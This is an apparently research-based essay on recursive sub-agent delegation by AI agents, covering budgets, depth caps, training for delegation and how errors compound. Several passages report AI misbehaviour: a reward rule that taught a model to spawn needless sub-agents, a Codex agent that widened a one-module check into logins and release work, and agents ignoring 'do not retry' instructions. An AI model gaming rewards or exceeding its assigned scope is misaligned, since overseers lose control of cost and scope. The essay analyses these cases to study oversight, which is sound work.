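1 + m + m² + … + m^(K−1)

This is the formula for a tree with a depth cap of K − 1, so twenty slots allow about as much growth as a depth cap of 19. With twenty slots, the mean is 57 agents at m = 1.1, about 6,600 at m = 1.5, and over a million at m = 2. A million agents would take more than seven months at 200 an hour. With three slots, the mean at m = 2 is only seven agents.

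This limit on the mean disappears if agents repeat refused requests until a slot is free, or if the software queues them. The whole tree still gets built, but later. The instruction not to retry in Claude Code's error message therefore matters, but the model may ignore it, and attempts succeed again as soon as a slot is free.

### Limits on the total

A lifetime budget is the only one of these limits that bounds the total number of sub-agents at any offspring mean, fan-out or job length. Claude Code had such a budget for three weeks, the limit of 200 sub-agents per session, but Anthropic removed it so that long-running sessions could keep creating agents. The problem was probably that the limit counted sub-agents across the whole session, which can contain many tasks. At m = 0.9, a task uses nine sub-agents on average, so about 22 ordinary tasks would exhaust the budget even if none of them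 ran away. Users could reset the count only by clearing the conversation. A limit per task would avoid this problem if the software can detect where each task ends.

Claude Code still has spending limits. The changelog mentions an optional dollar budget based on cost estimates, and organisations that connect through Anthropic's gateway can set a spending limit for each developer. Subscribers also have usage limits, but since 17 August Claude Code has by default resumed a session automatically when the limit resets. A usage limit therefore pauses a runaway tree and caps its weekly spending, but doesn't limit the run as a whole.

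Codex has a token budget that covers a whole tree. The developer rka-oai (2026), in *add rollout token budget configuration*, defined it as one limit shared by all the agent threads in a run. Operators can weight input and output tokens differently. According to Vaughan, the feature came out on 22 June, 18 days before the 826-task run. OpenAI's sample configuration still lists it as under development and off by default. The sample limit is 100,000 tokens, and rulestack's median run in Claude Code used about 800 times as many, so operators who turn the feature on will have to choose the limit carefully.

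The budget has two weaknesses. Codex adds up usage when a response is complete (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets*), so it can overspend in the same way as the safeguards Khan tested. Vaughan also notes that each fork, or copy of a session, gets its own budget counter, so a workflow that forks a session three times has several budgets where the operator intended one.

### What it costs to cut off unfinished work

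A tight budget saves money, but part of the remaining spending goes to runs that the budget stops before they finish. That share depends on the distribution of tree sizes. The table assumes Poisson offspring with m = 0.9, so without a budget every run would end by itself, after ten agents on average. The budget stops a run when it tries to exceed the stated number of agents.

| Budget in agents | Runs cut off | Mean agents per run | Share of all agents that worked in cut-off runs |
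|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 3.8 | 45% |
| 50 | 4% | 7.1 | 29% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 9.5 | 10% |
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A budget equal to the average cost of a run cuts spending by more than half, but if unfinished runs are worthless, 45% of the remaining spending is wasted. A budget of 20 times the average wastes about 10% and still stops a supercritical run. A generous budget is therefore a good safeguard against runaway growth, but it saves little money on ordinary runs.

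How much work is lost when an agent reaches a limit depends on how the software handles it. Codex aborts the current turn when the token budget runs out, but it sends reminders beforehand, by default after each tenth of the budget is used, so the agent can finish early with a shorter answer. In Claude Code, an operator can limit the number of turns a sub-agent takes. At that limit, the parent receives the output so far, marked as partial, and can resume the sub-agent with its history intact. If a usage limit or server error ends the run instead, the parent usually receives any text the sub-agent had written. If a foreground sub-agent had only called tools, the parent receives only an error.

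Nested trees are especially vulnerable because the user gets no answer until the root finishes. In OpenClaw, each parent combines its children's results before it reports to its own parent, and the root does this last. Suppose each of the 156 agents in a full tree with fan-out 5 and depth 3 costs the same, and most of that cost comes from doing its work or combining results. A budget for 150 agents covers the 125 at the bottom and the 25 above them, but not the last five parents or the root. The user pays 96% of the full price and gets no final answer. Codex's table tool loses much less when a worker fails, because it marks that row with an error and keeps the other rows.

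One remedy is for every agent to reserve part of its budget before it delegates. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes explicit resource limits for agents, includes a conservation rule that the total budget a parent gives its children must fit within its own. Suppose that each agent keeps 20% for combining results and divides the rest equally among five sub-agents. With a budget of one million tokens, the root keeps 200,000 and each child receives 160,000. Each grandchild receives 25,600, and an agent at depth 3 receives 4,096, which is probably too little for any useful work. The operator would need to raise the budget, reduce the fan-out or stop at depth 2.

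A shared pool divided money unevenly in Khan's test, but individual limits can correct this. Since 31 October, Anthropic's gateway has let a group of human developers share a monthly budget, with an individual limit for each member. The same arrangement could work for sub-agents. If five sub-agents share 100,000 tokens and each can use at most 40,000, one difficult subtask can get twice an equal share and still leave 60,000 tokens for the other four. The parent could also use its rule to ration risk instead of tokens.

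### Human review

People can supervise only so many agents, and that limit may be lower than the software's limits. Davenport argues that a person can follow fewer than about ten agents. Claude Code's default allows at least twice that many at once, not counting teams and workflows.

At 200 agents an hour, a reviewer checking every agent's output would have 18 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, one person can check 20 agents an hour, which is as many as two slots running six-minute jobs can complete. Claude Code also shows every sub-agent's permission requests in the main session, so if each agent asks once per job, the user faces a prompt every 18 seconds. A hurried user may then choose an answer that Claude Code applies for the rest of the session, including in the main conversation.

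One reply to Davenport is that people can read summaries instead of following each agent. The products already work this way. In an interactive Claude Code session, only the summaries of top-level sub-agents come back, so with fan-out 5 and depth 3 the user has five reports to consider instead of 155. But a mistake at depth 3 can reach the user only through two further layers of summary, and either may leave out the detail that would have revealed it. In one of Claude Code's permission modes, a separate classifier reviews a sub-agent's work and final report before delivery.

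People can also check a random sample, which works well for common errors and badly for rare ones. Suppose a reviewer reads the output of 10 of 156 agents. If 16 of the 156 made a mistake, the chance of finding at least one is about two thirds. If only one did, the chance is 6%. An operator can use a sample to learn that a fleet of agents is unreliable, but sampling offers little protection when a single error can ruin the result.

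## Agents trained to decide when to delegate

Caps and budgets limit the size of the tree, but they don't change how often an agent tries to delegate or how well it divides the work. Both depend on the model, so training can change them. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning for this. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the choices that led to above-average rewards more likely.

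### How an agent starts copies of itself

The agents act by writing short Python programs, which the surrounding software runs. One of the functions they can call is `launch_subagent`. A delegation has four steps:

1. The parent calls the function with a goal. Depending on the task, it can add a piece of text to work on or a number of steps that the sub-agent may take.
2. The software starts a new copy of the same model with a fresh context window and gives it the goal.
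3. The sub-agent works in the same way as its parent. It can start sub-agents of its own until it reaches the depth cap.
4. The parent receives the result as an ordinary value in its program. It can store the value, combine it with others or pass it to another sub-agent.

A parent can start its sub-agents all at once, or one at a time when each needs the previous result. Because one model runs every agent in the tree, training has to make it good at both assigning work and doing it.

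### How rewards reach parents and children

Each agent receives its own reward:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its sub-agents that succeeded)

Success is a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the delegation bonus. An agent without sub-agents gets no bonus. With λ = 0.4, an agent that completes its task earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 1.27 if two of its three sub-agents succeed.

Training compares each agent's reward with the average reward of the root agents in the other runs of the same task. Gandhi and colleagues used eight runs per task. Suppose the root fails in one run and the other seven roots average 0.5. A sub-agent that scored 1 in the failed run is 0.5 above that average, so training still reinforces what it did.

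Deep levels usually contain the most agents and could dominate the training, so Gandhi and colleagues give every depth the same total weight. In a crafting game, the model trained this way succeeded 89% of the time. The success rate was 75% without the weighting, 79% when sub-agents inherited the root's reward, and 61% with both changes.

Gandhi and colleagues also tried a bonus for the number of successful sub-agents rather than the share that succeeded. Under that rule, an agent that fails its own task but has three sub-agents succeed at trivial jobs gets 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, more than an agent that does its task alone. The reward therefore trained the model to raise its offspring mean by starting more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary jobs. The number of sub-agents grew out of control, and the success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps.

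Rewarding the share kept training stable but left some incentive to delegate needlessly. An agent that succeeds alone earns 1, while one that also delegates a single trivial job earns 1.4. If every agent delegated one job, the offspring mean would be one, and each run would be a chain that ends only at the depth cap. This doesn't seem to have happened in the one main experiment that used the bonus, where nearly all successful runs stopped at depth 1 although the cap was 2. Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero in the other two main experiments.

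### Results against a single agent

The experiments covered three kinds of task. In TextCraft-Synth, a game modelled on Minecraft, the agent must make an item whose ingredients may themselves need making. Easy items take two or three layers of crafting, medium ones four to six and hard ones seven to nine. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on medium items only, and capped depth at 6 in training and 12 in testing. In Oolong-Real, the agent answers questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. In DeepDive, it answers questions that require a chain of web searches, with a depth cap of 4. A program checked whether each sub-agent succeeded in the crafting game, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged success in the other two tasks.

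The single agent was the same model, trained on the same tasks without the ability to delegate. Each cell gives the single agent's result first and the recursive agent's second. Steps, time and tokens are averages over tasks where both agents succeeded or, for Oolong-Real, where both scored above zero.

| Task | Success or score | Steps | Seconds | Thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, easy | 97% / 100% | 11 / 21 | 7 / 9 | 25 / 34 |
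| TextCraft-Synth, medium | 87% / 98% | 60 / 109 | 38 / 21 | 775 / 181 |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard | 20% / 88% | 252 / 694 | 180 / 73 | 8,619 / 1,225 |
| Oolong-Real | 0.20 / 0.32 | 7 / 62 | 13 / 175 | 15 / 325 |
| DeepDive | 24% / 40% | 5 / 121 | 13 / 233 | 20 / 561 |

On hard crafting tasks, the recursive agent took almost three times as many steps as the single agent but used a seventh of the tokens, because no agent had to reread a very long history. It was also faster, since 84% of its sub-agents ran in parallel with others. The saving in money would be smaller, because cached tokens cost less and nearly all of the single agent's input was cached, according to an estimate that assumes perfect caching. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new input tokens, and output tokens cost five times as much as new input tokens, the single agent would cost about 1.5 times as much as the recursive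 one.

DeepDive shows the opposite pattern, with only 1.6% of delegations running in parallel because each search depends on the one before. On questions that a single agent could answer in five steps, the recursive agent used 28 times as many tokens. Most of that delegation was probably wasted, so the model had learned to answer more questions by delegating but had not learned to recognise the easy ones.

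Gandhi and colleagues allowed each recursive agent 25 steps on the crafting and search tasks. A run of 694 steps therefore needs at least 28 agents, and one of 121 steps needs at least five.

Extra attempts did not close the gap. With 25 tries at each hard crafting task, and credit if any of them worked, the single agent solved 48% of the tasks. The recursive agent solved 88% with one run per task, taking about half as many steps in total. When Gandhi and colleagues limited the context window to 8,000 tokens, the single agent's overall success on the crafting game fell from 73% to 24%, while the recursive agent's fell only from 96% to 95%. On a much easier task, finding one relevant email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first but ended up no better.

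It is less clear how much the agents decided for themselves. In the recursive agent's crafting prompt, delegating intermediate ingredients was "highly recommended". On DeepDive, the runs that solved questions the single agent couldn't solve reached depth 4. Gandhi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent spends more effort on harder questions, but depth 4 was also the cap, so the cap may have stopped these trees from growing deeper.

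Training a model to delegate helps much more than only prompting it to. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an untrained 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on TextCraft-Synth rose from 23% to 26% when it was able to delegate, and reached 69% after training with Gandhi and colleagues' method. A single agent that Lyu, Li and colleagues trained reached only 33%, but that comparison is probably unfair because they limited each agent to 20 steps and included an even harder class of items.

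### Whether deeper recursion helps

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested the effect of depth directly. The system stores a long document as a variable in a programming environment, so the model never has to read it all at once. The model writes code that cuts out pieces and sends them to other models. At depth 1, those models only answer, while at depth 2 or 3 they can also write code and call other models.

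| Model and task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, labelling and counting entries | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, research across 1,000 documents | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, questions about code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, comparing pairs of entries | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
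| Qwen3-Coder, labelling and counting entries | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, research across 1,000 documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

With GPT-5, going from depth 1 to depth 3 helped a lot on one task, which has only 20 questions, and made little difference on the others. The average cost on that task rose only from 33 to 39 cents. With Qwen3-Coder, the same change lowered scores on three of the four tasks. On questions about code, the version that could not make any calls did best, and depth 3 cost nine times as much.

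Zhang and colleagues blame Qwen3-Coder's frequent programming errors. A model has to write code to make further calls, and that code can contain syntax errors that a direct answer can't, so each extra level adds places where the run can fail. Qwen3-Coder also tended to delegate everything, making thousands of calls for basic tasks, until Zhang and colleagues added a line to its prompt warning against this, so the offspring mean can evidently depend on a single sentence in the prompt. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

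In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and added depth 2. On the labelling task, DeepSeek scored 42.1 at depth 1 and 33.7 at depth 2, while Kimi scored 60.0 and 55.0. Each setting was run once on 20 questions, so each drop amounts to less than two questions and could be due to chance. The increase in time is much less likely to be. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a phrase in a long text without recursion, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. In one depth-2 run, it was supposed to find a "magic number" hidden in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

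Deeper recursion looks better when the task itself has several layers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebSwarm*, built a system for web searches in which each agent receives a goal and one of four modes:

- An *atom* agent looks up a fact and cannot delegate.
- A *deep* agent alternates between sub-agents that propose an answer and sub-agents that check it.
- An *entity-collect* agent sends out several searchers to compile a complete list.
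- A *wide* agent divides a large job among sub-agents, which can have any of the four modes.

Given a request for a table of the products of six spirits brands, WebSwarm started a branch for each brand. Each branch listed the brand's products and then started agents to look up each product's details. When Song and colleagues allowed only the root to delegate, accuracy on difficult research questions fell from 68.0% to 63.5%, and the score for filling in large tables fell from 74.4 to 68.4.

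How an agent divides a task also affects the cost. Before a wide agent delegates, WebSwarm briefly checks how the web organises the information. For a list of Taylor Swift's concerts since 2010, it found a Wikipedia page for each tour and started six agents, one per tour, instead of one per year. Without this step, the table-filling tasks took an average of 240 web calls instead of 137, with no loss of accuracy. Even with it, WebSwarm costs more than a single agent.

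In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and colleagues (2026) made each sub-agent a full agent with its own files, tools and ability to delegate. The parent writes a script that can start one sub-agent for every entry in a document. With GPT-5, this system scored 81.4% on questions about long documents, compared with 71.8% for a Codex-style agent that relied on text matching. They set the depth limit to 3 and did not vary it, so the gain supports delegation but doesn't show whether deeper trees help. They also did not measure the cost with GPT-5. If every agent started 1,772 sub-agents, the number of entries in one of their documents, the third level would contain 5.6 billion agents, but in practice a sub-agent with a single entry has little left to divide.

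In *When to Use Subagents* (2026), raising the depth cap from 1 to 2 or 3 tended to lower scores and use more tokens on two benchmarks, as did allowing more agents. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for depth. It proves, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that recursion whose depth grows with the problem can solve problems that a single model can't, even one that manages its context well, for instance by summarising as it goes. Recursion to a fixed depth has no such advantage. But the theorem is about what is possible in principle, and the experiments suggest that models of 2025 and 2026 often lose more to mistakes at each extra level than they gain.

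### Offspring means that change with depth

A sensible agent gives each sub-agent a smaller task than its own, so the offspring mean can fall with depth. The standard Galton-Watson process keeps this mean constant.

If m₀ is the mean fan-out of the root, m₁ the mean fan-out of agents at depth 1, and so on, then

mean size of generation n = m₀ × m₁ × … × mₙ₋₁

Suppose the root starts four sub-agents on average, and the mean number of sub-agents per agent halves with each level: 4, 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The generations, starting with the root, then average 1, 4, 8, 8, 4, 1 and 1/8 agents, and the whole tree averages about 26. With a constant mean of 4, the fifth generation alone would average 1,024.

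If the product of the offspring means approaches zero, the tree is certain to end, because the chance that a generation contains any agents can't exceed its mean size. A steadily falling offspring mean doesn't guarantee that the product approaches zero. The sequence 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, … keeps falling but never drops below one, so the mean generation size levels off near 4.8.

Agents at the same depth can have very different tasks, so depth is only a stand-in for the kind of task an agent has. In WebSwarm, for example, an atom agent never delegates, and deep and entity-collect agents start only atom agents. A tree can therefore grow without end only through wide agents that start other wide agents. Suppose each wide agent starts 20 sub-agents, of which an average of 0.5 are wide and the rest are atoms. The wide agents form a subcritical process with m = 0.5, so the tree eventually stops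 growing despite the 20 sub-agents per wide agent. A tree that begins with one wide agent has an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 wide agents, which together start 40 sub-agents, so it averages 41 agents in total.

### A task that halves at every step

Splitting tasks into smaller ones can guarantee that a tree ends, even without a cap. For example, an agent might start with a task of 64 units, such as 64 files to check. Every agent with more than one unit splits its task in half and gives each half to a sub-agent. An agent with one unit does the work itself.

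| Depth | Agents | Units per agent | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 0 |

The fan-out is 2 at every split, above the threshold of one, and a Galton-Watson process with that fan-out would never stop. This tree stops at depth 6 with 127 agents. An observer who saw only the first five levels could distinguish the two by the size of the tasks, but not by the number of agents.

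Even if the splits are unequal, the total is always 127, because dividing the units between two sub-agents, with at least one unit each and no overlap, always takes 63 splits and produces 64 final pieces. Only the depth changes. If every agent hands one unit to one sub-agent and the rest to the other, the tree is 63 levels deep. A depth cap of 3 would cut off either version, but equal splits would leave eight agents with eight units each, while the lopsided version would leave one agent with 61.

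A larger fan-out makes this kind of tree smaller because fewer agents do nothing but pass work on. If each agent splits its task eight ways, the tree has 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 agents.

TextCraft-Synth has a similar built-in guarantee. An ingredient always takes fewer layers of crafting than the item it goes into, so an agent that delegates only ingredients must eventually reach items that need no crafting. The game also gives the agent the number of layers. Most tasks outside games have no such number, so the good results in TextCraft-Synth are harder to transfer to them.

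### What breaks the guarantee

The argument fails if a sub-agent can receive a task as large as its parent's. Suppose that in the 64-unit example, each sub-agent has a probability ε of receiving the parent's whole task instead of half. Let T(n) be the mean number of agents for a task of n units, with T(1) = 1. Then

T(n) = 1 + 2 × [εT(n) + (1 − ε)T(n/2)]

and solving for T(n) gives

T(n) = (1 + 2(1 − ε)T(n/2)) / (1 − 2ε)

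| Chance ε that a sub-agent gets the whole task | Mean agents for 64 units |
|---|---|
| 0 | 127 |
| 10% | 258 |
| 25% | 1,457 |
| 40% | 93,311 |
| 50% | infinite |

The agents that hold a task of the same size form a Galton-Watson process with offspring mean 2ε, which reaches the earlier threshold of 1 at ε = 1/2. Occasional lapses make the tree bigger but still finite, while the tree may never stop growing if ε exceeds 1/2.

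Training can encourage the mistake of handing an entire task to one sub-agent. To reward good division of labour, Lyu and colleagues give each delegation in a successful run a reward equal to the share of the tree's final agents, those without sub-agents, that descend from it. They intend trivial hand-offs to earn almost nothing. But if the root hands its entire task to one sub-agent, every final agent descends from that delegation, which earns the full reward. If the root splits the task evenly among four sub-agents, each delegation earns only a quarter. This reward would be risky without a limit on the tree's depth, but their cap of 3 kept any chain of such hand-offs short. The reward helped on the hardest tasks in a second game, where success rose from 5% to 23%.

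A sub-agent can also widen the task, as Codex did in July 2026 when it extended a check of one module's user interface to logins and release preparation. If each sub-agent adds as much work as its parent's split removed, the tasks never get smaller. Overlap between sub-agents can also make the tree very large. Suppose each of an agent's two sub-agents receives three quarters of its task, and an agent delegates only if it has more than one unit. Each task is still smaller than its parent's, so the tree ends, but only at depth 15, with 65,535 agents.

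One remedy is to have ordinary code do the splitting instead of the model. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces the free-form code of recursive language models with a fixed program that cuts a text of length n into k equal pieces, and cuts those again until none is longer than a limit τ. The depth is log(n/τ)/log(k), rounded up, and the number of final pieces is k raised to the depth. For 64 units, k = 2 and τ = 1, the program makes 63 splits and 64 model calls, plus one call at the start to identify the type of task. The fixed program beat free-form recursion in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine models and four tasks, and was roughly three to four times as fast.

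The proof works because the software can measure the length of a text and check that every piece is shorter. Nobody has a comparable measure for a goal such as "fix the login bug", so an agent that delegates in plain language can break the rule without any program detecting it.

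## A model of how errors combine in a tree of subtasks

A run can stop in time, stay within its budget and still return a wrong answer. Nicolini (2026), in *Toward a reliability theory of AI compound systems*, models how errors at single agents add up to a wrong result at the root. The tree is random, as in a branching process. Each agent either answers directly or decomposes its task and delegates the parts, and it returns a correct result with probability

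R = p(answer) × a + p(decompose) × d

Here a is the chance that a direct answer is correct, and d is the chance that the result is correct if the agent decomposes the task. Each sub-agent has its own R, defined in the same way, so the calculation runs from the bottom of the tree to the root.

Nicolini separates three ways a decomposition can fail. The split may be bad, so that the parts wouldn't complete the task even if the sub-agents did them all correctly. For example, an agent renaming a function throughout a program may assign the source files and forget the tests. A sub-agent may fail at its part. Or the parent may merge correct results badly, perhaps by dropping one. These failures have different remedies. A stronger model for the sub-agents won't help if none of them was assigned the tests.

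Suppose an agent splits a task correctly 95% of the time, each of its four sub-agents succeeds 95% of the time, and the agent merges correct results properly 98% of the time. If the task needs all four parts, the probability of success when the agent decomposes it is d = 0.95 × 0.95⁴ × 0.98 ≈ 76%. If the agent decomposes half the time and succeeds 60% of the time when it works alone, its overall success rate R is 68%.

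### Chains and half-lives

The simplest case is a chain of n steps that must all be right. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and nothing repairs an error, the chain succeeds with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to calculate that the probability of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(1 − e) steps, where e is the error rate per step. It falls to one half after 69 steps at an error rate of 1%, and after 693 steps at 0.1%. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

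Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that real agents roughly follow this pattern. The data came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, whose paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' success with the time human experts needed for the same tasks. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the agent has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Ord explained the pattern by proposing that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the task.

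Under this model, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025 with a measured half-life of 59 minutes, that would be 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across AI models, however, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, while a constant rate implies a factor of about three.

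### Is the error rate constant?

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant error rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/c)ᵏ) for some constant c. The error rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans.

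The difference is large when tasks require high reliability. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would reach 99% success on tasks of just under two minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of about six seconds if k = 0.6. Ord calls such estimates "deeply uncertain", because another curve that fits the data slightly better gives a task length for 99% success twenty times that of the Weibull curve.

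The error rate may also appear to fall only because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance per hour. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate would give 25% for two-hour tasks. The error rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that tasks do differ this much. Of the tasks near the limit of its ability, an agent running GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

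In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a mixture of constant error rates can produce any success curve of METR's standard form if the task length at 80% success is at most a quarter of the length at 50% success. Kwa and colleagues measured 50% lengths four to six times the 80% lengths, which satisfies that condition. The same curves are also compatible with an error rate that rises within each task.

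Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao used them to reanalyse two releases of METR's data. In the older release, the runs suggested a rising error rate for all five of the strongest agents. The evidence in the newer release was weaker. Three of the five agents that Zhao could test in the same way showed a rising rate, but none of ten agents did when the analysis included only tasks that human testers had timed. The method also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

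Zhao's own experiments contradict that assumption. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did a series of simple calculations, each using the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. A follow-up experiment traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and presented the remaining 24 steps as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task.

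Sinha and colleagues found another reason errors become more frequent. They planted wrong results in a model's record of its earlier steps, and the more they planted, the more often the model got later steps wrong. Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. Both experiments used artificial arithmetic tasks, so they show that error rates can rise within a task but not how much they rise in ordinary agent work.

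The time a task takes a human may be a poor substitute for its number of steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems and found almost no increase in difficulty between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that completes 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of thirty-minute ones.

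Whether delegation helps depends on how the error rate changes during a task. Suppose one agent succeeds at a task half the time, and the task divides into four equal parts, all necessary. Suppose also that splitting and merging are perfect and that each part behaves like a fresh task of its length. If the error rate is constant, four sub-agents also succeed together 50% of the time, because each step carries the same risk whichever agent takes it. At k = 1.5, where the error rate rises during a task, they succeed 71% of the time, because none of them reaches the late stage where errors are frequent. At k = 0.6, where the error rate falls, they succeed only 30% of the time, because each goes through the risky opening stage again. If the low k only reflects a mixture of easy and hard tasks, perfect splitting and merging leave the success rate unchanged, and errors in either step lower it.

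### When every part must be right

The chain formula also applies to a tree in which every agent's work is necessary. The node error rate e is the chance that an agent gets its own part wrong, which for a parent means splitting the task or merging the results badly. A tree with n nodes succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Tree | Necessary nodes | Success at e = 1% | Success at e = 0.1% | Node error rate for 90% success |
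|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-out 5, depth 1 | 6 | 94% | 99% | 1.7% |
| Fan-out 5, depth 2 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 0.34% |
| Fan-out 8, depth 2 | 73 | 48% | 93% | 0.14% |
| Fan-out 2, depth 6 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 0.08% |
| Fan-out 5, depth 3 | 156 | 21% | 86% | 0.07% |
| Fan-out 5, depth 5 | 3,906 | about 0 | 2% | 0.003% |

Depth and fan-out affect the result only through the number of necessary nodes. A chain of 156 agents, or a root with 155 sub-agents, would have the same 21% chance of success as the tree with fan-out 5 and depth 3. The rows with 73 and 127 nodes show two ways of splitting the 64-unit task from the previous section. Splitting it eight ways instead of in half at each level raises the chance of success from 28% to 48% at a 1% error rate. This advantage shrinks if a parent merging eight results makes more mistakes than a parent merging two.

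When the size of the tree is random, success has to be averaged over the possible sizes. The generating function f from the first section does this. The tree is correct if the root gets its own part right and every sub-tree below it is correct, so

R = (1 − e) × f(R)

In the earlier example with two attempts and p = 0.45, the average tree has ten agents. At a node error rate of 5%, a tree of exactly ten agents, all of which must be right, would succeed 60% of the time. The equation gives 74% because tree size varies, and in many runs the root creates no sub-agents. Those runs succeed 95% of the time. In a tree that never stops growing, the chance that every node is right falls to zero.

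These figures assume that errors are independent. Even if they aren't, the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the nodes' error rates. Nicolini uses this bound, and *Raven* (2026), which describes software for combining agent systems, derives a similar one for steps that depend on each other. With 156 nodes at 0.1%, the sum is 15.6%, so the tree succeeds at least 84% of the time however the errors are related. At 1% the sum exceeds 100%, so the bound is no longer informative. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, adds that the tree can't be more reliable than its least reliable node. A tree of 156 nodes with 1% error rates can thus succeed anywhere between 0% and 99% of the time. It would reach 99% if all the errors fell in the same 1% of runs, so in this model the tree fails less often when errors occur together than when they are independent.

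Errors within a single agent's run do cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. In the runs with labels for every step, a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. An estimate of e from logs should therefore use the rate of first errors, counted only while everything so far is correct. Suppose an agent errs on 5% of the steps that follow a correct step and on 60% of those that follow a wrong one. About 11% of its steps are then wrong. Using 11% for e in the chain formula gives a 3% chance of 30 correct steps in a row, but the real chance is 21%, which is what the formula gives when e is 5%.

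### When one good child is enough

A parent can also give several sub-agents the same task and keep the best result. Extra children then add chances of success instead of chances of failure. If each of K children succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, at least one of them succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − r)ᴷ

If three independent attempts at a subtask each have a 70% chance of success, all three fail 2.7% of the time, so a parent that always recognises a correct result succeeds 97% of the time. If the parent picks a correct result only 90% of the time when one exists, it succeeds 88% of the time. Five attempts would raise these figures to 99.8% and 90%. Further attempts would help very little, because the parent would still make selection errors.

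Independence matters more here than in a tree of necessary parts, and errors that occur together now reduce the chance of success. METR's figures for GPT-5 illustrate this. Suppose that the agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time. A single attempt then succeeds 50% of the time on average. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance on every task, three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. Here they succeed only 62.5% of the time, even with a perfect selector, because extra attempts don't help with tasks that the agent always or never solves. Shared errors also make voting among the attempts less effective.

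Rahman and colleagues measured the gain from selection on real agent tasks. They trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to find mistakes in agents' runs, and used it to choose among several runs of the same task. The success rate rose on three sets of tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2% for command-line tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% for programming tasks and from 50.1% to 53.2% for biology tasks.

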